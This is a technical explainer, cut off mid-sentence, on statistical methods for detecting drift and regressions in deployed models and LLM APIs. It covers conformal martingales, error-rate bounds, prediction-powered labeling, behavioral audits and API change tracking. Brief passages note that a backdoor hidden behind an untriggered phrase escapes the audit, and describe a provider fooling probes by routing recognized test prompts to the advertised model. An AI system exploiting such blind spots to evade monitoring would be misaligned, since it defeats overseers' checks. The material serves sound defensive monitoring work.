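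Suppose coding questions rise from 20% to 60% of an assistant's traffic, and answers to them have always had higher fault scores than other answers. Of the nine outputs in the comparison sample, two are coding answers that scored 0.5 and 0.7, and seven are other answers that scored below 0.3. A new coding answer scores 0.6. With θ = 0.5, its ordinary p-value is 1.5/10 = 0.15, and a run of such answers would look like a regression.

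Coding questions are now three times as common as before and other questions half as common, so WATCH would give them weights of 3 and 0.5. The three coding scores and seven other scores have a total weight of 3 × 3 + 7 × 0.5 = 12.5. The one higher score contributes 3 and the new score contributes half its weight of 3, or 1.5. The weighted p-value is therefore 4.5/12.5 = 0.36, so the new answer is not unusual for a coding answer.

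In practice the weights of 3 and 0.5 are not known in advance. The monitor has to estimate the density ratio, which is how much more or less common each kind of input has become, by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. The null hypothesis is then that the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged and the estimated ratio is correct. An alarm may therefore mean only that the estimate is poor. A second, unweighted martingale monitors the inputs alone and starts the reweighting when it detects a shift. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the likely cause is a concept shift. If both do, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to work.

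Prinster and colleagues first tested a harmless shift in medical spending data. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, but the ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, while the weighted one didn't. On images whose brightness they altered, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level, when more than half of the images were still clean. The weighted one raised an alarm only at the most severe level, when 30% were clean.

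This tolerance barely slowed detection when the shift was harmful. The table shows the average delay in detecting concept shifts, with the false-alarm probability limited to 1%. The last column shows results for an earlier betting method that counts how often the true value falls outside the prediction interval.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Counting missed intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
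| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weighted martingale's advantage over counting misses is much smaller when the methods control the average run length instead. On the bicycle data, the delays are then 156 for the weighted martingale and 154 for counting misses. All the monitored models were fairly small neural networks for tables and images, and Prinster and colleagues leave foundation models and AI agents to future work.

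Early versions of the WATCH paper stated that weighted p-values are independent for any null distribution, but there is a counterexample with only three observations. A review of the theory by the language model Claude Opus 5, during the paper's revision, led to the discovery of this gap. The corrected theorem adds the condition that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Covariate shift of the kind WATCH tests meets this condition.

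Another gap is that the proof of independence applies when each observation is ranked among all the earlier ones, but to save computation, WATCH freezes its comparison sample once reweighting begins. Chance variation in that sample then affects all the later p-values, so the 1% limit on false alarms does not strictly follow from the theorem.

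## Can it ignore harmless changes and manage with few human labels?

A conformal martingale can raise an alarm at any lasting change, and WATCH ignores only changes in the mix of inputs. A team usually wants to know whether, and by how much, the assistant's error rate has risen. It can test this directly by comparing the error rate since launch with the healthy error rate. The comparison requires true labels, which for language models usually come from people reading outputs, so the number of labels needed soon becomes the main difficulty.

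### A limit on the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the null hypothesis that the error rate has risen by no more than a tolerance ε. A rise smaller than ε counts as harmless, whatever caused it. Their monitor uses two bounds:

- U is an upper bound on the healthy error rate. The team computes it once, from the calibration set, and it falls below the true healthy rate with probability at most δ_S.
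- L_t is a lower bound on the running error rate, which is the average of the expected error rates of all outputs since launch. It comes from a confidence sequence, so the probability that it ever exceeds the running rate is at most δ_T.

The monitor raises an alarm when L_t > U + ε. If 200 of 10,000 calibration outputs are faulty and δ_S = 2.5%, U is about 2.3%. With a tolerance ε of one percentage point, the monitor raises an alarm when L_t passes 3.3%.

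If both bounds hold and the assistant is within tolerance, then

L_t ≤ running rate ≤ healthy rate + ε ≤ U + ε,

and there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail, which happens with probability at most δ_S + δ_T. Podkopaev and Ramdas usually give each bound half of the total. The upper bound also protects a team whose calibration set looks too good. If only 15 of 1,000 calibration outputs are faulty, the team works with about 2.5% instead of 1.5%.

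Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the error rate to drift in any way after launch. They assume only that the outputs are independent and the scores are bounded, and they use a form of the empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence that can follow an average that changes over time.

One experiment tested the monitor on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Clean digits raised no alarms, and some distortions were harmless. Only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically was consistently harmful, although to a person it is arguably the mildest distortion. In another test, a model gave each photograph a set of candidate labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. With a tolerance of five points, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused alarms.

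For comparison, the paper tested conformal martingales on two simulated drifts. One raised the share of a class from 10% to 45% and did little harm, while the other raised it from 50% to 85% and made the model much worse. The martingales behaved similarly in both cases, even though their scores reflected prediction errors. As expected, they also never grew when a harmful shift was present from the first observation. A monitor that compares the model's error rate with a healthy one can detect such a shift.

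A small calibration set makes the monitor more tolerant than the team intended. In one simulation with 1,000 calibration examples, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated error rate, and the tolerance added another five.

### What a running average costs

Suppose the error rate jumps by J after n healthy outputs. After k more outputs, the running rate has risen by Jk/(n + k), which exceeds the tolerance only when

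k > nε / (J − ε).

With 10,000 healthy outputs, a jump of 0.10 and a tolerance of 0.02, this takes 2,500 outputs. In the running example, with a jump of 0.03 and a tolerance of 0.01, it takes 5,000. The monitor then needs enough evidence to confirm the rise, and with the 10,000-output calibration set and δ_S = δ_T = 2.5%, the wait comes to about 12,000 outputs. The delay grows in proportion to the assistant's age, as it did for a single e-process.

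A better bound can't remove the first part of this delay, because the null hypothesis is true until the running rate passes the limit, and any alarm before then would be false. A running average suits a team that cares about lasting damage and wants to ignore a bad hour, but it is a poor way to catch a faulty release from the night before.

An e-detector tests a different null hypothesis, that the expected error rate of every output, given the past, is at most the limit m = U + ε. The gambler's factor is still 1 + λ(x − m), but m is now the limit instead of the healthy mean. With a limit of 4% and a threshold of 100,000, the best bet detects the jump from 2% to 12% in about 210 outputs, however long the assistant has been running. For the regression to 5%, with a limit of 3.3%, the delay is about 2,900 outputs, compared with 707 without a tolerance, because the limit permits part of the rise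 and each output therefore provides less evidence.

The e-detector guarantees an average run length instead of a lifetime limit, and only if U is above the healthy rate. It also counts a short excursion above the limit as a genuine violation, even if the average since launch is fine. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a similar conversion, which starts a separate test at every time step and has an average run length of at least 1/δ. GLIDE's guide suggests averaging only the most recent batches, but each new window is a new test, so false alarms can accumulate again.

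### Machine labels on everything, human labels on a few

If people can read only a small sample of outputs, the lower bound rises slowly. A judge model can label every output, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to remove the judge's bias. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds it into the monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

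At each time step, people label a few outputs and the judge labels those and many others. The estimated error rate is

human average + η × (judge's average on the other outputs − judge's average on the human-labeled outputs),

where the weight η sets how far to trust the judge. Suppose people find 5 faults in 100 outputs. The judge flags 8 of the same 100, and 7% of the other 900 that day. With η = 1 the estimate is 5% + (7% − 8%) = 4%. By the judge's reckoning, the human sample contained slightly more bad outputs than usual, so the estimate comes down.

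To see why the estimate is unbiased, let R be the true error rate that day and m the judge's expected flag rate. If the human sample is random, the judge's average has the same expectation, m, in both groups. The expected estimate is therefore

R + η(m − m) = R.

The judge can be far too strict or too lenient without biasing the estimate, because its bias cancels. But the weight η must be predictable, meaning that it is chosen before the team sees the day's labels. Otherwise the team could always pick the weight that gave the highest estimate, and R would no longer be the estimate's expected value. Zhang and colleagues compute η from the previous 60 time steps.

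If the judge's labels are plentiful and have correlation ρ with the human labels, the best weight multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.7, the team needs about half as many human labels for the same precision, but at 0.3 it needs only 9% fewer. Using the judge also means that the estimate can lie between −η and 1 + η, so the monitor has to rescale it to the range from 0 to 1, which shrinks the signal. Zhang and colleagues show that the judge speeds up detection only if it reduces the variance enough to make up for this.

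In their language-model experiment, they monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, on questions from several public benchmarks. From step 200 they mixed in harder questions, chosen because a larger model had also failed them. Each step supplied one true label and 15 machine labels. The running error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor that also used machine labels raised its alarm at about step 500, and the one that used only true labels did so at about step 530.

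The gain depended on the labeling model. This table gives the average step at which the alarm came.

| Labeling model | Fixed weight, η = 1 | Weight learned from past steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the weakest labeler and a fixed weight, the machine labels were almost useless, but the strongest labeler cut the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 170. That reduction is useful but modest for 15 extra labels at every step. The experiments also allowed a generous 25% false-alarm probability by default, and a stricter limit would lengthen all of these delays.

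### What the guarantee still assumes

The false-alarm guarantee that Zhang and colleagues call "assumption-free" holds for any judge, however bad, and any pattern of drift, but it depends on how the team collects its labels.

The human-labeled outputs must be a random sample of the same traffic that the judge labels. Many teams instead review the outputs that users complain about. Suppose that 20% of the reviewed outputs are faulty, and that the judge flags 15% of the reviewed outputs and 2% of the rest. For a healthy assistant with a true fault rate of 2%, the estimate is then 20% + (2% − 15%) = 7%. The judge's bias doesn't cancel because its two averages have different expectations, so the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm.

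The method also treats every output as an independent draw, but when a user retries one failing prompt twenty times, the twenty faults carry little more information than one. It needs at least one human label at every time step and a calibration set drawn independently from healthy traffic, and it assumes the human labels are correct. A change in the judge, the problem that *Who Drifted* (2026) studies, doesn't bias the estimate as long as the same version labels both groups.

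### Prediction-powered e-values

The same correction works inside a single bet. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, let a random draw decide whether a person checks each output, with a probability π that the team sets beforehand. Write e(judge) for the gambler's factor according to the judge's label and e(human) for the factor according to the human one. If nobody checks the output, she multiplies her wealth by e(judge). If somebody does, she multiplies it by

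[e(human) − (1 − π) e(judge)] / π.

The average over the random draw is

(1 − π) e(judge) + π × [e(human) − (1 − π) e(judge)] / π = e(human).

Her expected factor is the same as if people had labeled everything, so a test supermartingale remains one. The method can therefore convert any of the earlier monitors built from such factors, including e-detectors. The team may also retrain the judge or change π during monitoring, as long as it uses only past data to do so.

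But wealth must not become negative, which limits how few labels the team can use. If a is the smallest possible factor and b the largest, π must be at least 1 − a/b. The gambler in the running example has factors of 0.969 and 2.5, so people would have to check at least 61% of the outputs.

To have people check only 5% of outputs, she has to reduce her stake from 3.1% of her wealth to about 0.1%. If the judge always agrees with the human reviewers, she then needs about 1,980 outputs to detect the regression at α = 5%, and people check 99 of them. If she ignored the judge and bet her full stake on the checked outputs alone, she would need 184 checks, which requires 3,680 outputs. In this example, even a perfect judge saves only about half the labels, because she must bet as if it might be wrong.

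Csillag and colleagues monitored a model that predicts types of forest, with true labels for about 0.5% of the observations. As they corrupted more and more labels to simulate drift, the prediction-powered test raised its alarm far sooner than a test on the true labels alone. A third monitor, which treated the machine labels as true, was the fastest, but it raised its alarm before the error rate had passed the limit, with very strong apparent evidence. When they introduced a sudden change instead, a prediction-powered change detector found it, but a detector using only the true labels did not.

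They also tried choosing which observations to label, instead of giving each the same chance of being labeled. This raised the alarm only slightly earlier and used slightly more labels. Similarly, a theorem by Sfyraki and Wang, cited in *Who Drifted*, shows that when estimating a mean with machine predictions, concentrating labels where the model is uncertain is asymptotically no better than a fixed budget.

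### Monitoring with no new labels

In medicine or lending, the true outcome may arrive months after the prediction. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use labels only before launch. They train a second model, called an error estimator, to predict from the input how wrong the main model will be. They count an input as risky if its predicted error is above a chosen cutoff, and monitor the share of risky inputs.

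Suppose the estimator marks 4% of the calibration inputs as risky and the main model handles half of those correctly, so false marks make up 2% of all inputs. If the share marked as risky later rises to 9% and false marks still make up at most 2%, the main model must be getting at least 7% of all inputs wrong. The monitor computes a time-uniform lower bound on the marked share minus the false-mark share and compares it with the calibration error rate plus a tolerance.

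Instead of labels, the monitor relies on false marks being no more common, averaged over the time since launch, than they were in calibration. A harmless change can break this condition. If a marketing campaign brings in coding questions that look risky but that the assistant answers well, all the additional marks are false, and the monitor reports a regression that hasn't happened. The estimator also uses only inputs, so it can't detect when the correct answers change but the inputs don't.

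Amoukou and colleagues checked the condition on their own data and found that it held only about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point. An excess of one point hardly matters if the error rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, but it is a third of a rise from 2% to 5%.

The method still did much better than the obvious alternative of averaging the estimated errors as if they were real. Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of shifts in four datasets by leaving groups out of the training data and bringing them back later. A shift counted as harmful if the same kind of monitor, given the true labels, raised an alarm.

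| | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Created shifts, share of risky inputs | 83% | 11% |
| Created shifts, average estimated error | 67% | 41% |
| US census data, share of risky inputs | 48% | 1.9% |
| US census data, average estimated error | 1% | 19% |

In the census experiment, the monitor missed about half of the harmful shifts when models trained on one state's 2014 data had to predict incomes in other states and years. These figures also come from a more sensitive version of the test, which compares only the errors that the estimator catches before launch with those it catches after. The version described above raised fewer false alarms but detected far less, including none of the shifts in a dataset of California house prices.

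Zhang and colleagues compared their monitor with a later label-free one on an image task with gradually increasing noise. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only true labels did so at about step 800. The label-free monitor never raised one. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that even a correct label-free alarm can't measure how much worse the model has become. A small random sample of human labels therefore seems well worth its cost whenever a team can get one.

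### Naive checking and valid monitoring side by side

GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant that hallucinates in 28% of conversations, where the limit is 30%. Every week a judge labels 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. The judge overestimates the hallucination rate by 10 percentage points, and its labels have a 0.7 correlation with the human labels. Over 50 weeks without drift, computing a fresh confidence interval each week gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the prediction-powered monitor gave none.

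In a second simulation, the hallucination rate began to climb after week 15 and reached 63% in week 45. The weekly intervals gave their first alarm in week 10, before anything had changed. The true rate passed 30% in week 18, and the average since launch passed it in week 25. The monitor raised its alarm in week 38, when the assistant was hallucinating in about 55% of conversations.

This is a long delay, especially since the simulation used a confidence level of 70%, which allows a 30% chance of ever raising a false alarm. At 95%, the alarm would have come even later. The alarm was slow because there were only 20 human labels a week and the 15 healthy weeks kept the average low. A team that wanted to act on a rate of 35% or 40% would need more labels or an e-detector.

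One run of each kind proves little about error rates, so GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* repeats the comparison on 250 simulated streams of 100 batches, with a false-alarm limit of 20%. The false-alarm rate of weekly-style checking exceeded the limit before the streams ended. The rates of the two valid monitors, one with machine labels and one with human labels alone, stayed near zero. Their alarm thresholds are therefore stricter than the guarantee requires, which delays detection. When the error rate jumped, the monitor with machine labels detected the change more often and sooner than the one with human labels alone.

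## How is the method applied to language-model outputs?

All of these monitors take a stream of scores as input. A team can produce this stream by scoring the model's answers to test prompts, called probes, or its answers to real users.

### Probes and live traffic

A team that uses probes draws each prompt at random from a fixed pool and sends it in a fresh conversation. This random sampling makes the scores independent draws from one distribution as long as the model and its serving software stay the same. But Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ventor-QTest* that repeated answers can depend on each other if the server caches answers or processes requests in batches.

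Probes can reveal a new model version, a changed system prompt or a serving fault, but not a change in what users ask. Live traffic can reveal all four, but the team doesn't control how that data is generated. Xie argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for live conversations, because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops.

Both designs are slow when a fault affects few requests. Suppose a routing fault like Anthropic's raises the flag rate of misrouted requests from 2% to 21%. When it affects 16% of requests, the overall rate is 5%, as in the running example, and detection takes about 184 outputs. When it affects 0.8%, as Anthropic's did at first, the overall rate is 2.15% and detection takes about 52,000 outputs. A large service produces that many outputs quickly, but an outside auditor would have to pay for about 52,000 probes.

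### The behavioral-shift audit

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use probes to compare a model with an earlier, approved version. They send each prompt to both versions, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Write b for the old version's score and b′ for the new version's. The gambler multiplies her wealth by

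(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε),

where φ is the betting function and ε is the tolerance, the size of change that the auditor accepts.

The betting function φ is a small neural network that learns to give high values to scores typical of the old version and low values to scores typical of the new one. After each batch of prompts, the software retrains φ on all the pairs so far to maximize the average of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)), then uses it on the next batch. The auditor doesn't need to know in advance how the scores will change, and the test can detect a change in their spread as well as their average.

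The values of φ stay strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, so wealth can't become negative. If the tolerance is zero and both versions have the same score distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same expected value, so the expected factor is 1. This holds for any φ chosen before the pair arrives, even if both scores depend on how hard the prompt is.

For a positive tolerance, Richter and colleagues define the distance D between the versions as the largest expected value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed φ can achieve. The null hypothesis is that D is at most ε. Then

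expected factor ≤ (1 + D) / exp(ε) ≤ (1 + ε) / exp(ε) ≤ 1,

because exp(ε) is never less than 1 + ε. Each factor is therefore an e-value, wealth is a test supermartingale, and an alarm at 1/α has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most α.

In the running example with zero tolerance, wealth stays the same when the judge gives both outputs in a pair the same verdict. The best bet multiplies wealth by 1.44 when the judge flags only the new version's output and by 0.56 when it flags only the old version's. If the versions' faults are independent, log-wealth grows by 0.0069 per pair, so detection takes about 437 pairs. A gambler who knows that the healthy rate is 2% needs 184 outputs. The audit can be run without knowing that rate, but only while the old version is still running.

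The tolerance can make the test miss rises well above the permitted one. Suppose the auditor accepts a rise in the flag rate from 2% to 3%. If φ can take almost any value between −1/2 and 1/2, the distance for that rise is 0.01, so ε is 0.01. Dividing by exp(0.01) subtracts 0.01 from the log-growth of every pair, while a rise to 5% adds only 0.0069. Wealth then shrinks on average, even though the flag rate has risen by three times the permitted amount.

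Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects every distance above ε, but only if φ learns well enough to keep log-wealth growing, which no φ can do in this example. With a tighter cap that keeps φ between −0.15 and 0.15, the distance for the permitted rise falls to 0.003, and detecting the rise to 5% takes about 970 pairs.

### Toxicity and translation tests

Richter and colleagues first tried the audit with zero tolerance on Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, three open models of seven to eight billion parameters. They undid the models' safety training by training them further on harmful answers, and saved ten versions of each model during this training. An automatic rater scored the answers for toxicity. With α at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the audit raised an alarm in almost 80% of runs even for the Llama version closest to the original. The audit needed fewer prompts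 to detect versions that had changed more.

To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. In 24 runs per model, each with up to 4,000 prompts, the audit gave one false alarm for Llama and none for Gemma or Mistral. They also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, after every 25 prompts. It gave two false alarms for Llama, two for Gemma and none for Mistral.

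These numbers are too small to distinguish the two methods. The repeated test's false-alarm rate was also much lower than the 37% that Pocock tabulated for 100 looks, probably because both sets of answers came from the same prompts, so their scores rose and fell together. An ordinary two-sample test assumes independent samples, which makes it too cautious in that case.

The tolerance test used five new versions of Llama 3, each trained on a different group of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics or turning code into text. This training made the model's answers more toxic on average. The tolerance ε was 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model under different sampling settings. At this tolerance, the audit detected all five new versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. It detected a version less often as ε rose toward that version's estimated distance from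 the original.

At two tolerances above one version's estimated distance, 3 of 24 runs still raised an alarm. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, 24 runs would produce three or more false alarms about 12% of the time. Some of these alarms may also have been correct, since the estimated distances can be lower than the true ones. For some models, the estimates were still rising after Richter and colleagues had used every prompt in the dataset.

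A translation test compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model of the same size. The tolerance was the estimated distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in the prompt. The audit detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. Aya's translations were better, so the change the audit correctly detected was an improvement.

When they repeated the test with larger versions of both models, ten runs of up to 600 prompts found no difference. Worked examples had improved the larger Llama's translations almost as much as switching to Aya did, so the tolerance covered nearly all of the change from switching.

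The audit can't detect a change that its prompts never trigger. For example, a backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a secret phrase. If no prompt contains the trigger, the scores stay the same and the test finds no evidence of the backdoor. Richter and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that some behaviors, such as deception, are hard to score.

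### Tracking commercial APIs

Customers who reach a model only through a provider's API usually can't run the old version beside the new one. They can instead record some of the model's answers and compare later answers with them.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and request one token, a word or part of a word. They record the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so they compare averages over several old requests with averages over several new ones. A permutation test checks whether the averages differ by more than they would if the old and new requests were shuffled together.

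The test could detect a single step of further training on small open models. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model served by one provider.)

They also watched 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The combined tracking time was about 43 years, which amounts to 375,000 hourly comparisons. If nothing had changed, the permutation test at the 5% level would have given nearly 19,000 false alarms.

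For live alarms they used a rule of thumb instead. An alarm required the difference between two adjacent windows of 24 requests to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and also above a fixed minimum. This strict rule probably gives few false alarms, but they didn't derive a limit on how many. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. At temperature zero, a model is supposed to choose its most probable token every time, so a small change in the model usually leaves the answer the same. The method therefore looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost tied for most probable. Rounding and noise on the servers determine which of these tokens is chosen, so repeated requests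 produce different answers. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that repeated requests all produce the same answer.

The B3IT test raises an alarm if an answer appears in the old record or the new sample but not in both. If two answers are equally likely and the old record is long enough to contain both, a false alarm occurs when all n new requests give the same answer. The probability of this is 2^(1−n), which is 25% for three requests. With 14 requests a day, the chance of any false alarm over a year would be at most 365 × 2^(−13), or about 4.5%. This calculation works for a planned year but not for a monitor with no end date.

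In live use, they sent each of 53 endpoints up to five border inputs, three times per input, once a day for 23 days. They reported a change only if the average difference from the record stayed below a cutoff for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. They found eight changes this way. Together AI's changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The four-day rule has no calculated false-alarm rate either, and it delays every report by at least four days.

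*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method for detecting providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. IRIS requests random numbers or strings, because each model produces them with its own biases. A classifier counts the answers that look atypical of the advertised model. IRIS fixes the number of requests before the audit begins. On pairs of models that it could distinguish well, it detected the diversion of 30% of requests in 85% of audits on average, with 1.7% false positives.

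Wu and colleagues compare a provider's answers with the probabilities from a trusted copy of the same open model. They compute p-values by simulation for one collection period and correct them for the number of providers tested. An e-process would suit this setting because the trusted copy supplies the probabilities expected from a healthy model, which are needed for a likelihood-ratio bet.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Limit on false alarms |
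|---|---|---|
| Behavioral-shift audit | Both versions running and a scoring function | Lifetime probability of at most α |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | One test at a time; live alarms follow a rule of thumb |
| B3IT | Text only | One test at a time; live alarms follow a rule of thumb |
| IRIS | Text and samples from known models | One audit of fixed size |
| Ventor-QTest | Text and a trusted copy with known probabilities | One collection period, across all providers tested |

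These limits don't help if the provider recognizes the probes. Wu and colleagues describe a provider that sends suspected test prompts to the advertised model and all other requests to a cheaper one. The null hypothesis is then true for the probes, so the test can't detect that customers are getting a different model.

### Learning what to bet on in live text

Live text usually comes without a second answer for comparison, and the team may not know which score would reveal the next change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor learn a score as it goes. They call it a witness function: a function f of the text whose values should be higher after the change than before. For each new text, the software does the following:

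1. It chooses f, with values between 0 and 1, using only earlier texts.
2. It computes f for the new text.
3. It subtracts the average of f over a calibration set of healthy texts. The difference is the return r.
4. It updates the total of a Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector with the factor 1 + λr, where λ = 0.5.

Suppose f scores how much a restaurant review is about the atmosphere, and averages 0.5 over the calibration set. A new review that scores 0.9 gives a return of 0.4 and a factor of 1.2. A review that scores 0.1 gives a factor of 0.8.

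To choose the witness function f, the software estimates when a change might have happened, labels the texts before that point as old and the rest as new, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's output is f. Even if nothing has changed, the classifier will find some difference, because any two batches of texts differ by chance. But a chance difference doesn't help predict the next text, so a bet on it earns nothing on average. After a real change, the difference persists in later texts, so the bets become profitable.

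The software must keep the calibration texts out of this training. A classifier trained on them with the label "old" could memorize them and give them low values. The value of any new text would then seem high by comparison, even if nothing had changed.

Zhou and colleagues compare several ways of describing the texts to the classifier. One uses embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Another uses concepts proposed by the language model GPT-4.1 mini, which extracts key phrases from each text. The software groups these phrases into topics and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most. The model then turns these topics into yes-or-no questions and answers each question for one text at a time. An ensemble averages the embedding and concept detectors.

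They tested the monitors on streams of restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes, with 30 healthy examples for calibration.

| Stream | What changed | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rose from 52% to 88% | Concepts, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then concepts |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then concepts |
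| Clinical notes | The vendor updated an AI scribe | Ensemble and embeddings |

On the restaurant reviews, the concept monitor learned to check whether a review mentioned the atmosphere. It was only slightly slower than a monitor given the true direction of the change in advance. Zhou and colleagues also gave a fixed monitor a written description of the right change, but it was still slow, because the embedding of a description may not point in the direction the real texts move. For the white crowns, the concept monitor sometimes learned to check for the opposite feature, a dark head.

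### The clinical-scribe study

The clinical notes came from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco. An AI scribe drafts a note about each visit, and the clinician corrects the draft before signing it. Zhou and colleagues monitored these corrections before and after an update to the scribe on February 25, 2026.

In one stream, the concept monitor checked whether the clinician had removed unnecessary, redundant or irrelevant content. It detected such removals in 91% of notes before the update and 68% after it. Many rheumatologists also said that the new drafts had a better structure and less unnecessary information, so this change was again an improvement. The update altered the drafts in many ways at once, which probably explains why the monitor based on embeddings detected it faster than the one based on a few questions. But the hospital's AI operations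 team found the concepts more useful for deciding what to improve next. The concept monitor cost a median of $13.59 per stream of 250 notes.

Zhou and colleagues replayed an update whose date was already known. They drew each stream at random from 300 notes written in the 60 days before the update and 190 written in the 60 days after. Random drawing removes any pattern by clinician or day of the week. The results are therefore good evidence that the method can find such a change, but little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms on the hospital's real sequence of notes. Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms on unchanged streams of reviews and photographs, and only for the monitors that didn't use a language model.

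### What a small calibration set does to the guarantee

The software estimates the healthy average of f from 30 examples and subtracts that estimate. The bets would be fair if it subtracted the true average, but because it uses the same 30 examples for the whole stream, the error in the estimate doesn't average out over time. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the method an asymptotic e-detector. Their theorem guarantees an average run length of at least the threshold A only in the limit as the calibration set grows without bound.

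The theorem also requires the set of possible witness functions to be simple enough that calibration averages become accurate for all of them at once. This condition is hard to check when a language model can propose almost any question.

Suppose the monitor settles on one question whose answer is yes for half of all healthy texts. About 18% of calibration sets of 30 will contain 12 or fewer yes answers. With 12 yes answers, the software subtracts 0.4 instead of 0.5. A yes then multiplies wealth by 1.3 and a no by 0.8, so log-wealth grows by about 0.0196 per text on average, even though nothing has changed. Wealth reaches 10,000 after about 470 texts, although the team expected an average run length of at least 10,000.

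Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found that the average run length was above its target in every simulated setting except a calibration set of 10 with a target of 10,000. These averages cover many calibration sets, so they can hide the unlucky ones that cause early alarms. If a set contains too many yes answers, the bets become unfavorable and the monitor may run almost forever without an alarm, which raises the average. But a hospital has only one calibration set, and would get early alarms if that set were unlucky.

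The problem is worse at high thresholds because the intended run length is proportional to A, while a gambler with a steady unfair advantage reaches A in a time proportional to ln A. At A = 300, the unlucky monitor raises its alarm after about 290 texts, close to the intended average. Zhou and colleagues used thresholds of about this size on the real data. In their simulations at A = 300, a monitor with 30 calibration examples raised alarms at similar times to one that knew the true average.

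A team that scores 1,000 outputs a day and accepts one false alarm a year needs an alarm threshold of A = 365,000, which requires a much larger calibration set. If the set had about 600 texts, fewer than one such set in 500 would make log-wealth in the yes-or-no example grow on a stream that has not drifted. Smaller calibration errors could still shorten the average time between false alarms.

The team could also subtract an upper confidence bound instead of the average, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do for error rates. This would slow detection, and the bound would have to cover every question the monitor might use. The model that answers the questions must also stay the same, or its new answers will no longer be comparable with its calibration answers.

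### Monitoring in production

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an account of an e-process or e-detector monitoring a live language-model service. The clinical-scribe study comes closest, but it replayed old notes. Xie proposes sequential alarms for deployed models but doesn't report a deployment. Companies may use such monitors without publishing the results.

Published accounts of production monitoring describe other statistics. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) presents ProxyDrift, which monitors an application with hundreds of millions of users. ProxyDrift works on structured summaries of the data to protect users' privacy, and measures drift with a score calibrated by permutation. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), industrial monitoring tools have converged on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous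 measurements and the Population Stability Index for categories.

The Population Stability Index measures how far the shares of different categories have moved. For each category, it multiplies the change in share by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and then adds up the results. For a flag rate that rises from 2% to 5%, this gives

0.03 × ln(0.05/0.02) − 0.03 × ln(0.95/0.98) ≈ 0.028.

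A common rule of thumb is to treat any value below 0.1 as stable. A team that followed this rule would ignore the regression, no matter how many outputs it had scored.

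## How can a team tell what has changed?

An assistant can become much worse for some of its users while its overall flag rate barely moves. Suppose legal questions make up 2% of the traffic, and a new release raises their flag rate from 2% to 20%. If everything else stays at 2%, the overall rate is

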